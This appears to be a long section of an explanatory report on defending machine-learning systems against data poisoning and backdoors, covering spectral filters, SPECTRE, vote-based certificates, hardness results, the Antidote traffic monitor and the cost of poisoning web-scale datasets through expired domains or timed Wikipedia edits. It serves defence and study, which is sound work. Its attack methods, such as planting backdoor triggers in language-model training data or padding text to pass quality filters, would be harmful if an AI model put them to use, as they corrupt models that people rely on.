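5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and train again.

This is close to one round of the filter, applied to features instead of raw data. Tran and his co-authors tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In most cases, the retrained network rarely gave triggered images the attacker's label, and its rate differed by less than one percentage point from that of a network trained on clean data.

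The method works only if the poisoned images form a group far enough from the clean ones. As with the filter, a group with share ε at distance g adds ε(1 − ε)g² to the variance. If the clean features have variance 1 and 5% of a class is poisoned, a distance of 4.6 doubles the variance. With a share of 0.00016%, as in Souly and colleagues' largest model, the distance would have to be about 790 for the same effect. A language model's training text also has no class labels, so the defender can't use them to search a smaller group where the share is higher.

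Real features also vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean images of a class have a variance of 25 in a direction related to their backgrounds, and the poisoned images raise the variance in another direction from 1 to 2. The background direction still has the largest variance, so the defender removes clean images with unusual backgrounds.

To address this problem, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues use robust statistics in *SPECTRE* (2021) to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean features. They then rescale the features so that the clean ones have a variance of about 1 in every direction. This reduces the variance for backgrounds from 25 to 1, so the direction with variance 2 stands out. Their score combines many directions and gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its excess variance, so it can detect several groups of poisoned images at once.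 In their experiments on images, SPECTRE removed backdoors that earlier defences missed.

Rescaling makes triggered images easier to find only if the network already represents them far from the others. It may not, and an attacker who knows the defence can try to keep them close. The guarantees of robust statistics apply to the features only if the clean features are stable, which is hard to establish when the network learned its features partly from poisoned data.

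### Is it a backdoor or an ordinary feature?

Suppose 50 of 10,000 training emails contain the word "Stellaport", and all 50 are labelled "legitimate". A company of that name may have started writing to its customers, or a spammer may have planted the emails so that the filter will later let through his advertisements containing the word. The training set is identical in both cases, but a filter that learns to treat the word as a sign of legitimate email is right in the first case and has a backdoor in the second.

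*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that this problem is general, because without assumptions about the clean data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. The readings of a million posed the same difficulty, since they could be planted or a genuine part of the distribution. The paper concludes that every detection method depends on some assumption, even if its designers don't state it. Spectral methods, for instance, assume that the poisoned examples are separate in feature space.

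They prove that their own method finds the poisoned examples if the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding training examples with that feature changes the model's answers on such examples. The assumption is plausible for a patch that flips a label every time, but an attacker could choose a weaker trigger, and a genuine feature may be stronger. In the spam example, the company's name is as reliable a sign of legitimate mail as any trigger.

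Inspecting the finished model may not reveal a backdoor either, because cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant one that no fast test can detect.

### Counting poisoned records and taking a vote

A defender can limit the effect of poisoned records without finding them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every input. A fixed rule uses only a record's content to assign it to a part, so adding or deleting a record changes one part and the model trained on it. Replacing a record changes at most two of each.

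Suppose 101 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 70 to 31 that a message is spam. An attacker who changes 19 parts can switch at most 19 votes, which still leaves a 51 to 50 majority for spam. Changing 20 parts could reverse the result to 50 to 51. The guarantee against changes to 19 or fewer parts is a *certificate*, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result by more than a stated amount. It requires no assumptions about how the clean data is distributed or what the planted records look like.

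The certificate applies to one input at a time, so it covers targeted poisoning and backdoors. If a message contains a trigger and the vote is 70 to 31, 19 or fewer planted records can't have changed the result. The certificate's bound is also a number of records rather than a share, which fits the experiments on language models. If the dataset grows tenfold, the defender can train ten times as many models on parts of the same size and tolerate more planted records.

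The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. When CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were split into 50 parts, each model had about 1,000 images, and the vote was right about 70% of the time, whereas ordinary networks exceed 90%. For at least half of the test images, the certificate covered nine added images. On handwritten digits, which a model can learn from far fewer examples, it covered more than 500. Training 101 models, each on about a hundredth of the data, takes about as much computing as training one model of the same size on all of it, but each prediction takes 101 times as much.

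Language models would lose a lot of accuracy under this defence. To guarantee a result against 250 planted documents, the defender needs a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models. If she divides the largest model's 260 billion training tokens equally among 500 models, each gets 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters.

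The certificate is conservative because it assumes that a single planted record can control a model's vote. If 250 documents are spread evenly over 101 parts, each part gets two or three, and in the experiments of Souly and colleagues 100 documents had no effect. The vote might well resist the attack even where the certificate doesn't guarantee it, but this is only a guess, because those experiments used much larger training sets.

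Goldblum and colleagues mention differentially private training as a gentler way to limit each record's influence. The method was developed to protect the privacy of people in a dataset, and it adds noise so that no single record can affect the model much. This gives some protection against a few planted records, but the protection weakens as their number grows.

### Why clean data doesn't stop evasion

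Even a defender who knows the clean distribution perfectly can be vulnerable to evasion. Suppose a message has 1,000 features, each with a variance of 1. Each feature averages 0.1 in legitimate messages and −0.1 in spam. The best classifier adds up the features and labels the message legitimate if the total is positive. The totals average 100 and −100, with a standard deviation of 31.6, so the classifier mislabels only 0.08% of messages.

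A spammer now adds 0.2, a fifth of a standard deviation, to each feature of his message. The average total for spam rises from −100 to 100, and the filter lets 99.9% of spam through. The defender already knows the averages exactly, so better estimates would not help. The classifier is vulnerable because it relies on many weak features, and small changes to each add up.

Certificates exist for evasion too, but they limit changes to the input instead of the training data. In *randomised smoothing*, the defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and returns the most common label. If the two most common labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change to the input shorter than

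r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, r is 0.64.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users can easily misread such a certificate. It guarantees that nearby inputs get the same label, but not that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. A model that gives every input the same label would get a certificate for all of them. In the example, the average spam message starts 3.2 from the boundary between the classes, and the spammer moves it by 6.3. This puts it as far inside the legitimate region as a genuine message, so smoothing would give it an equally large certificate.

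## When is robust estimation itself too hard?

Robust statistics was designed for attackers who control a limited share of the data, but it can fail even against them. In some cases, the poisoned data fit two different answers equally well, and no amount of computing would show which is right. In others, a long enough search would find the answer, but nobody knows a fast method, or the known fast methods need far more data.

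### When no learner can succeed

Suppose a spam filter has to classify two newsletters, Alpha and Beta. One is spam and makes up 5% of all spam. The other is legitimate and makes up 5% of all legitimate mail. The filter has to learn from examples which is which.

If Alpha is the spam, an attacker who controls a share β of the examples plants copies of Beta labelled as spam and copies of Alpha labelled as legitimate. Among the examples labelled as spam, Alpha then has a share of 0.05(1 − β) and Beta a share of β, which are equal when β = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. If Beta is the spam, the attacker does the reverse, and the training data look exactly the same.

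A filter that guesses wrong lets 5% of spam through and blocks 5% of legitimate mail. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* uses this argument to prove that an attacker who controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the training data can prevent any learner from getting its error below ε, however much data and computing time the learner has. The proof only requires two possible classifiers that differ as these two do. As described earlier, a classifier that tosses a coin for each copy can halve this error.

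With unlimited computing time, a learner can come fairly close to this limit. Kearns and Li show that choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves an error of ε if the attacker's share is below ε/4, which is 1.25% in the example. A fast learner may not get as close. They prove that if a fast learner could approach the limit for rules that require every feature on some list, it would also give a better approximation method for set cover, an NP-hard problem.

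Contamination can also increase how much data every method needs. Suppose the defender only wants to know whether the mean of normally distributed data is zero or at least a fixed distance from zero. With clean data in d dimensions, about √d records are enough. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proves that any robust test needs about d records, even if the contamination share is only a hundredth of that distance. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, the requirement rises from about 100 records to about 10,000.

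### Methods that only ask for averages

Proving that no fast algorithm exists is hard, so researchers often study one large family of algorithms at a time. A *statistical query* algorithm chooses bounded functions and receives the average of each over the whole distribution, with an error of up to τ, without seeing individual records. A defender needs about 1/τ² records to estimate each average from data. Gradient descent belongs to this family, and so does the filter, since it can run on estimated means and variances.

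Diakonikolas and his co-authors compare what is possible in principle with what these algorithms can do. The table leaves out constants and small changes to the exponents.

| What the defender wants to estimate | Records that are enough in principle | What a statistical query algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of normal data, with an error of order ε | d/ε² | more than polynomial time |
| Mean with only k non-zero entries | k log d | k² records, or more than polynomial time |
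| Variance in every direction, within a factor of two | d | d² records, or exponential time |

The proofs use data whose useful information is hidden in one direction, v. The data follow a standard normal distribution in every direction perpendicular to v, and some other distribution A along v. In high dimensions, exponentially many directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the data look almost perfectly normal along any direction nearly perpendicular to v.

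The algorithm could still find v if A had an unusual mean or variance. The proofs therefore use an A whose first m *moments* (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of the normal distribution. If the cosine between two possible hidden directions is c, the correlation between the resulting distributions is then only about c^(m+1). Each query can rule out only a few directions unless its answer is so precise that it requires about 1/c^(m+1) records. Randomly chosen directions in d dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√d, so that precision requires about d^((m+1)/2) records.

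For the variance problem, the attacker can match three moments, which gives d². Suppose the clean records have a variance of 0.1 along v. The attacker fabricates 10% of the data, centring these records at 2.85 and −2.85 along v, which raises the overall variance along v to 1. The covariance matrix then looks ordinary, although the clean data vary little in that direction.

For the mean, the attacker removes some clean records and adds false ones so that normal data with a shifted mean match the moments of unshifted data. He needs to do both, so the result doesn't rule out the more elaborate filter mentioned earlier, which works when he can only add records. The bound has little practical effect because the number of matched moments grows only like the fourth root of ln(1/ε), which is about 1.5 when ε is 1% and 2.3 when ε is one in a trillion.

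### A mean with few non-zero entries

Suppose each record contains a million numbers, and the true mean is 0.1 in 100 unknown places and 0 everywhere else. With 4,000 clean records, the average in each place has a random error of about 0.016, so the entries of 0.1 stand out.

An attacker who controls 10% of the data centres his records at −0.9 in those 100 places. Every average is then zero, because his 10% at −0.9 cancels the other 90% at 0.1. The largest remaining trace is the variance, which rises from 1 to 1.09 in each of the 100 places. With k places instead of 100 and a mean of the same length, the excess variance in each would be 9/k. A variance estimated from n records has a random error of about √(2/n), so the number of records the defender needs to detect the excess grows like k². Without the attack, she needs only about k log d records.

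The attack is much more visible if she looks at the right 100 places together, because the variance along the direction of the true mean is 10. But there are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 places out of a million, so she can't check them all.

The statistical query bound shows that no method in that family can do much better than k², even if the attacker can only add records. *Average-Case Lower Bounds for Learning Sparse Mixtures, Robust Estimation and Semirandom Adversaries* (2019) gives a different kind of evidence, based on the *planted clique* problem. An example of this problem is to find 100 people who have secretly been made friends with one another in a network of a million, where a coin toss decided whether each other pair became friends. A group of mutual friends that large would almost never arise by chance, but known fast methods only work for groups of about 1,000 or more.

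The paper uses a version of the problem with a hint. The people are divided into as many sections as the group has members, and each section contains one member. The paper proves that any fast robust method for estimating sparse means from far fewer than k² records would also solve this version. This holds even if the method's error is of order √ε instead of ε.

A proof of this kind covers every fast algorithm, including ones not yet invented, but only if the conjecture about the hidden group is true. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) extends the approach to several other problems. Brennan and Bresler support their conjectures partly by showing that statistical query algorithms fail on the problems they conjecture to be hard, so the two kinds of evidence aren't entirely independent.

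Recent work has made it faster to estimate sparse means but has not removed the k² gap. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) gives the first methods that work for broad families of distributions, take only about d² steps, and still need few records when k is small. For data with bounded variance, the error is of order k^(1/(2L))√ε, where L is a parameter of the method. For k = 100, the factor k^(1/(2L)) is 10 when L = 1 and 1.6 when L = 5.

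### What ruling out a family proves

A lower bound for one family of algorithms may only show that a different family is worth trying. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* studies linear classifiers whose clean examples all lie at least a distance γ from the boundary. It proves a limit on how much malicious noise any method can tolerate if it minimises a convex substitute for the number of mistakes. The paper then gives a simple, fast algorithm that doesn't minimise such a substitute and tolerates more noise, by a factor of order √log(1/γ).

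Researchers also often predict hardness using *low-degree polynomials*. They ask whether any polynomial in the data, with a limited number of factors in each term, can distinguish data with a hidden pattern from data without one. If none can, they usually take this as evidence that no fast algorithm can either. Some exceptions, such as Gaussian elimination, rely on exact algebra and fail when the data contains a little noise. In 2025, Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari found other kinds of exceptions, including one based on error-correcting codes.

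Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, found an exception in a special case of a well-studied problem, and it still holds when noise is added. In one version, 1% of the records are exactly zero in all 10,000 coordinates, and the rest are arranged so that polynomials can't reliably detect this, even if their degree grows like a power of the dimension. A program can find the zero records by reading the data once, since there are roughly nine among about 920 records. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that statistical query algorithms also fail on a related problem.

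This makes it less safe to infer that every fast algorithm fails because this family does, especially since the counterexample is itself a problem in robust statistics. The lower bounds for robust means are still correct theorems about the algorithms they cover.

### Labels that an attacker can flip

In the problems so far, the clean data follow a familiar kind of distribution. Without any assumption about the distribution, learning can be intractable even if the attacker can only change labels. In 2006, two groups proved that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some linear classifier is right on 99%.

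These proofs cover only learners that return a linear classifier. Amit Daniely removed this restriction in 2016 by proving that no fast learner of any kind can do noticeably better than guessing, even if some linear classifier is almost perfect. His proof assumes that it is hard to certify that no solution comes close to satisfying every equation in a random system. Each equation states whether the sum of a few unknown zeros and ones is odd or even. This assumption is less well established than the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms.

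The difficulty depends on which labels the attacker changes as well as how many. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, many fast learners can be adapted to handle any flip rate below one half. Assumptions about the inputs also help. When the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, all the fast methods for linear classifiers described earlier rely on such assumptions.

### When most of the data is false

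Suppose only 20% of the records are clean, and they form a cluster around the true mean. The attacker can create four more clusters of the same size and shape around other points. Any of the five could then be the clean one. A defender who must give a single answer can only guess, and a list needs at least five candidates to be sure of containing a good answer.

In *list-decodable learning*, the defender returns such a list. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant showed in 2017 that she can compute one quickly. If a share α of the data is clean and has a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the list contains on the order of 1/α candidates, and one of them lies within order 1/√α of the true mean, ignoring logarithms. For α = 0.2, 1/α is 5 and 1/√α is about 2.2. She can then use a small number of records she has verified herself to choose a candidate.

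An ordinary filter doesn't work here because the clean records may be the outliers. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart introduced a *multi-filter* for this problem in 2018. When the variance in some direction is too large, it does one of two things:

- If nearly all the records lie in one short interval along that direction, it removes the records far outside it.
- Otherwise, it splits the data into two overlapping sets, so that at least one of them keeps nearly all the clean records, and continues with each set separately.

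To keep the number of sets from growing out of control, the multi-filter splits a set only if the squares of the two new sizes add up to no more than the square of the old size. If it also discards sets smaller than half the size of the clean data, at most (2/α)² sets can remain, which is 100 for α = 0.2. Merging sets with similar means shortens the list further.

More accurate lists are possible if the clean data have thin tails, like a normal distribution. The best possible error is then of order √log(1/α), which is about 2.1 for α = 1%, compared with 10 for 1/√α. According to *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024), earlier fast methods for sparse means did no better than 1/√α. The paper gives more accurate methods, and their trade-off between accuracy and the amount of data needed is roughly the best possible for broad families of algorithms.

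Against a weaker attacker, it can be possible to find a single answer even if most of the data is false. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) studies regression where the errors in the outputs don't depend on the inputs. With enough data, the estimate converges to the true weights even when most outputs are wrong. The false outputs can't consistently fit a rival set of weights, unlike the four false clusters, which fit rival centres.

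### Does it help to hide the data from the attacker?

An *adaptive* attacker sees the sample before he changes it, while an *oblivious* one has to choose his changes to the distribution before the sample is drawn. Suppose a defender wants to estimate how many serial numbers are in use from records that each show one at random. If there are a million, a sample of 5,000 records contains about 12 repeated pairs, and if there are ten million, about one. An adaptive attacker can delete one record from each pair, about 0.25% of the data, and make a million serial numbers look like ten million. An oblivious attacker doesn't know which numbers will repeat, so he can't target those records.

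Blanc and Valiant prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) that a defender can cancel this advantage by collecting more data. She takes a method that works against the oblivious attacker, collects a much larger sample, and runs the method on a random subset of that sample. The adaptive attacker sees the whole sample but can't tell which records she will use. Earlier work had proved this only for attackers who add records and for statistical query algorithms.

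If the original method needs n records, the proof requires a sample of order n⁴, which is 10^12 for n = 1,000. Some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant show that counting serial numbers with M possible values takes about √M records against the oblivious attacker and about M against the adaptive one. The required sample can also grow with the logarithm of the number of possible values. The gap found in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* can exist because its distributions have infinitely many possible values.

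For simpler questions, the difference between the two attackers almost disappears. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers a defender who only has to decide which of two known distributions her data came from. She needs about the same number of records against either attacker, once the contamination share is slightly adjusted.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two attackers on classifiers. Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples the attacker may replace. Under *nasty noise*, the learning theorists' name for the strong adversary, the attacker chooses which examples to replace and can therefore remove the most informative clean ones. If fast learners have to work for every distribution of inputs, the two types of noise are essentially equivalent, because anything a fast learner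 can learn under malicious noise, some fast learner can also learn under the same rate of nasty noise, with an error at most 1% larger in relative terms.

For a fixed distribution of inputs, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For some learning problems, a fast learner can succeed with 1,000 times as much malicious noise as the level of nasty noise at which every fast learner does little better than guessing. The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography is based on them. The problems are artificial, and the learner in the proof uses an unusual trick. When the same input appears with both labels, the attacker must have produced at least one of them, and the learner uses this to work out what the attacker did. For learners that ignore such contradictory pairs, the gap is at most about a factor of two.

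### Which problems remain tractable

In linear regression, the difficulty of robust estimation depends heavily on the clean data. Let κ be the ratio of the inputs' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. Two features with equal variances and a correlation of 0.98 already give a κ of 99. Robust gradient methods have trouble when κ is large, because a small error in the gradient can then correspond to a large error in the weights.

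*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for normally distributed inputs whose prediction error is of order √(εκ) times the standard deviation of the noise. For ε = 1% and κ = 10, √(εκ) is 0.32. The algorithm needs about d/ε⁴ records, whereas the number needed by the previous fast method with this guarantee grew like d². The paper also proves that statistical query algorithms need about d² records to achieve a noticeably smaller error.

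The guarantee requires εκ to be below some constant. Above that constant, according to the paper, no known fast method provably beats predicting zero every time unless the defender has at least about ε²d² records. The paper gives evidence from low-degree polynomials that this difficulty is real, but the counterexample of Jia and Vijayaraghavan is a reason for some caution.

With more data, she can first estimate the covariance of the inputs and rescale them so that κ is close to 1. This used to take about d² records. Adil and colleagues report that a 2025 algorithm needs only slightly more than ε²d² + d. In 10,000 dimensions with 1% contamination, that is about 20,000 records instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. This result is consistent with the older lower bound of d², which applies when a larger share of the data is contaminated.

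Robust statistics is therefore tractable only for particular tasks and assumptions about the clean data. If the variance is bounded, a defender can estimate a mean quickly, with an error within a constant factor of the best possible. If the mean is sparse, she can still estimate it in polynomial time, but she probably needs about k² records instead of k log d. If she wants to learn a linear classifier without assuming anything about the inputs, Daniely's result suggests that no fast method exists, which would make robust learning intractable, like solving the hard games.

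## How can one tell which approach suits a given threat?

Before choosing a method, a defender has to find out whether her own system meets its assumptions. Five checks cover most cases.

1. Find out where the attacker acts. If he only alters the inputs of a finished model, robust estimates from the training data don't help.
2. Put a limit on the share of the data that he controls, and write down what enforces it.
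3. Check on data from a trusted source that the variance is limited in every direction. Better guarantees need limits on higher moments too.
4. Decide whether average error is the right goal. It isn't if one wrong answer, for one customer or after one trigger, would do serious harm.
5. List the attacker's options and what each is worth to him. If the list is short, or has the structure of a guard roster, and she knows the payoffs, she can solve the game, as airport security services do.

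Barreno and colleagues advise defenders who are unsure about an attacker's abilities to overestimate them. But they also note that attackers face limits. For example, an attacker may be able to send any message but not choose its label, because someone labels the training mail by hand.

In its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST lists data cleaning and robust training as defences against poisoning that makes a model worse in general. It considers targeted poisoning much harder to stop, and also recommends ordinary security measures against it, such as access controls and records of where data came from.

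### Averaging sensor readings

David Wagner studied the simplest case in *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (2004). Many cheap sensors report to a base station, which combines their readings into one number, and an attacker has taken over a few of the sensors. Wagner measures resilience by how many times larger the worst attack makes the typical error.

Suppose 100 thermometers each read the true temperature of 20 degrees with a random error of about 1 degree, and an attacker controls five of them. He can move the mean as far as he likes. If the base station limits all readings to between 0 and 40, five readings of 40 move the mean by 1 degree, which is ten times its usual error of 0.1. The same five readings move the median by only 0.07 degrees, and the median's typical error rises from about 0.125 to 0.145.

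This case passes the checks easily. The attacker acts through the data, somebody has to install each thermometer, and the errors are well behaved. But if the owner also wants to detect fires, estimating the average temperature is the wrong goal, because the median would ignore a fire that only three thermometers register.

### A network monitor pulled off course

The traffic monitor that Nelson and his co-workers made more robust is a harder case. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) first described the robust version, also called Antidote, and Nelson's dissertation covers it in more detail.

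The data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. The operator wants to detect when somebody floods one of the 144 routes between nodes, but can see only the total traffic on each link. The original monitor records these totals every five minutes. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four directions in which they vary most, and treats variation in those directions as normal. It subtracts the normal part from each new measurement and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. The operator retrains it every week.

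An attacker who plans a flood sends junk traffic along the same route during the training week. A constant amount would only shift the average, so he makes it uneven. In one scheme he watches a single link and, whenever its traffic x exceeds a threshold α, adds

(x − α)^θ,

where α is usually the average traffic and θ sets the strength of the attack. Peaks become higher, so the variance along his route grows.

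Suppose normal traffic has a standard deviation of 10 in its main direction and 2 along the target route, and the monitor keeps only one direction. The attacker adds 30 units to the route in a random fifth of the five-minute windows. This raises the variance along the route from 4 to 148, which exceeds the main direction's variance of 100. PCA now picks the route as the normal direction, so the monitor subtracts all of a later flood along that route as normal traffic.

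Antidote looks for the directions with the largest *median absolute deviation* instead of the largest variance. For a set of values r, it computes

spread = 1.4826 × median of |r − median(r)|.

The factor makes the result equal the standard deviation for normal data. In the example, this spread rises only from 2 to about 2.8 along the route. The direction with the largest spread tilts about 30 degrees towards the route, so more than four fifths of the flood's size remains visible.

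Nelson notes that there is generally no efficient way to find the best direction exactly, so Antidote tries a grid of angles between its current best direction and each coordinate axis, then searches more finely around the best angle. It also sets the alarm threshold from medians, because the leftover traffic had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so the usual threshold would have caused too many false alarms.

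As described earlier, junk traffic that raised the average load by 10% made the original monitor miss 28% of simulated floods instead of 3.67%. Antidote missed about half as many under the same attack. That attacker could see only one link. When the attacker knew the traffic on all links, including future traffic, the original monitor missed 38%. On clean data, Antidote worked almost as well as the original.

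A patient attacker can spread the poisoning over several weeks. When the attacker raised the load by 5% a week, the original monitor missed half of all floods after three weeks, even though it discarded suspicious traffic before each retraining. When the load grew by 2% a week for ten weeks, the original monitor missed more than half, while Antidote missed fewer than 20%. Against faster growth, Antidote improved over time because it detected more and more of the junk traffic and left it out of the next week's training data.

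These results come from simulated attacks on traffic from 2004. For the one-week tests, Nelson chose the two weeks on which the original monitor worked best. For the longer tests, he used artificial traffic because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the original monitor often worked badly even without an attack.

The monitor only partly passes the checks. The attacker acts through the training data, but he can add traffic in every window, so the operator can't be sure that the corrupted share stays below one half. Low average error is also a doubtful goal, since the attacker needs only one vulnerable route. Even without poisoning, the original monitor was bad at detecting floods on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles. Antidote did better than the original on most routes, and where it did slightly worse, both worked well.

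### Where does the value of ε come from?

Most guarantees in robust statistics depend on ε, the share of the data that is contaminated, which someone has to supply. Nobody can determine it from the data alone, because a group of unusual records may be planted or genuine.

A defender who can tell whether a record is false can audit a random sample. If she checks 300 records and finds no false ones, she can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%, because if ε were 1%, she would find none only 0.99^300 = 4.9% of the time. But to rule out a share of 0.00016%, which was enough for a backdoor in the largest model of the 2025 pre-training study, she would have to check almost two million records. An audit also misses planted records that look correct.

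If the defender underestimates how many readings are false, a guarantee can fail completely. Suppose five sensors report 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 50 and 50, and both 50s are false. A trimmed mean that allows for one false reading drops one value at each end and returns 17.4, while the median is still 1.2. If she overestimates the number, she throws away more honest data than necessary.

The defender may also know the attacker's share of the whole dataset but not his share of the category she is estimating. An attacker with 100 records out of 10,000 has 1% of the data. If he puts them all in a category with 50 genuine records, he has two thirds of that category, and robust statistics no longer protects an estimate for it.

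### Fake accounts

Many systems limit how much each account can contribute. This limits ε only if the attacker can't open more accounts. Let c be the cost of an account, B the attacker's budget, m the number of records allowed per account and n the number of honest records. Then he can plant mB/c records, and

ε = mB / (cn + mB).

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 honest records, and an attacker has $1,000 to spend on fake accounts that can each submit ten records. He controls 1% of the data if an account costs $100, but 91% if it costs 10 cents, and no robust average helps at 91%. Using many fake accounts to gain influence in this way is called a *Sybil attack*.

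Identity checks raise c by an amount that depends on what an attacker pays for an identity that passes, including a stolen or rented one. Rate limits lower m, but they may lower n as well. If honest users and the attacker's accounts each contribute ten records, a limit of one cuts the honest data and the attacker's data by the same factor, so ε doesn't change. Rate limits are useful when the attacker's accounts would otherwise post much more than honest users do.

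### What an outsider can buy or edit

Web-scale datasets have no accounts to count, but researchers have measured what it would cost to control part of one. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images. When a domain on the list expires, anybody can buy it and serve different images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In tests on their own copy, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

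Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but many datasets use official copies of the site made on a known schedule. An attacker can predict when an article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and edit it just before. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of the articles in the English copy. In the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

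They looked for signs that anybody had already used expired domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none. By 2026, deliberately bad data was reaching web archives by another route. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against the programs that collect training data. They found 564 documents produced by these tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and one page in FineWeb, a dataset prepared for training language models.

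One of the tools supplies computer code with deliberate mistakes. Two thirds of its samples were defective, but 93.6% passed a public set of quality filters, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters mostly check format. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to every paragraph of its text raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. Passing the filters doesn't mean that the 564 documents harmed any model. Unlike the 250 documents in the pre-training study, they didn't all teach the same response to one trigger.

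Attackers may have more opportunity to poison data through public comments. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated, planted comments could reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to a modern training set. Rewriting the text with a language model before training, as some developers do, removed crude attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

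### Making a limit credible

When a dataset is a list of image addresses, the maintainer can publish a *cryptographic hash* of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the image does. Anyone who downloads an image later can check its fingerprint against the published one and discard the image if they differ. This stops an attacker who buys a domain after the list is made, but not one who already owned it. It also loses a lot of data. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original fingerprints. Most of the others had probably just been resized or saved again.

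Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a whole day. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so Carlini and colleagues calculate that the random order would protect almost 90% of articles from a malicious edit timed to the copy. Holding the copy back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections from that day would catch about 90% of bad edits instead of half. The random order works less well against an attacker with many accounts, who can repeat an edit after someone removes it.

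*Provenance records* show who supplied each piece of data, when, and who controlled the source at the time. They let the defender count sources instead of documents, and remove everything from a source that turns out to be hostile. They have to include changes of ownership. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reported in August 2026 that one criminal group held more than 10,000 domains and had spent an estimated $7 million on expired names, whose good reputation it inherited. The group used them to spread malware, but someone poisoning a dataset could buy expired names too. Security Affairs' *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware* concludes that defenders shouldn't trust a domain just because it is old.

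### Honest records that look false

Suppose 60 of 10,000 patients have a rare condition that puts their readings far from everyone else's. A defender who sets ε to 1% allows a filter to remove about 100 honest records, which may well include all 60 of these patients' records. The average hardly moves, so the guarantee still holds, but a model trained on the remaining data gets no examples of the condition.

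Defences that discard unusual data can discard small groups, as when the filter removed people from Turkey and Eastern Europe from the genetic data and the aggregation rules discounted unusual hospitals. Carlini and colleagues repeat other researchers' warning that careless filtering of web data is likely to erase the experiences of marginalised people. Small groups can also be easier to attack. Of the 35 non-English Wikipedias in the study, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, so a developer who dropped the most exposed sources would lose text in some of the languages that have the least.

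One remedy is to filter each group separately, so that a rare condition is no longer unusual within its group. This requires a reliable group label and enough records, and it makes a small group easier to attack, since someone who adds 100 false patients to the 60 real ones has the majority. The defender can also have people review what the filter removed, contact the source of a suspicious group before discarding it, and measure errors for each group before and after filtering. Keeping a small set of verified records from each group that the filter cannot remove would guarantee that no group disappears. These remedies take time and money, but they add information that the filter doesn't have.

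### Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

Cullen and colleagues describe how defences against evasion repeatedly failed. Researchers trained models to resist attacks that take one step along the gradient, and attackers switched to several steps. Researchers then tried defensive distillation, which attackers also defeated. Each defence was a best response to the last attack. The outlier rules that failed against clustered planted points had the same weakness.

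The tests of Antidote leave this question open. The attack designed with full knowledge of the network was the strongest against the original monitor but the weakest against Antidote, because it was meant to increase variance. A crude attack that added the same amount of junk traffic at random times worked better against Antidote.

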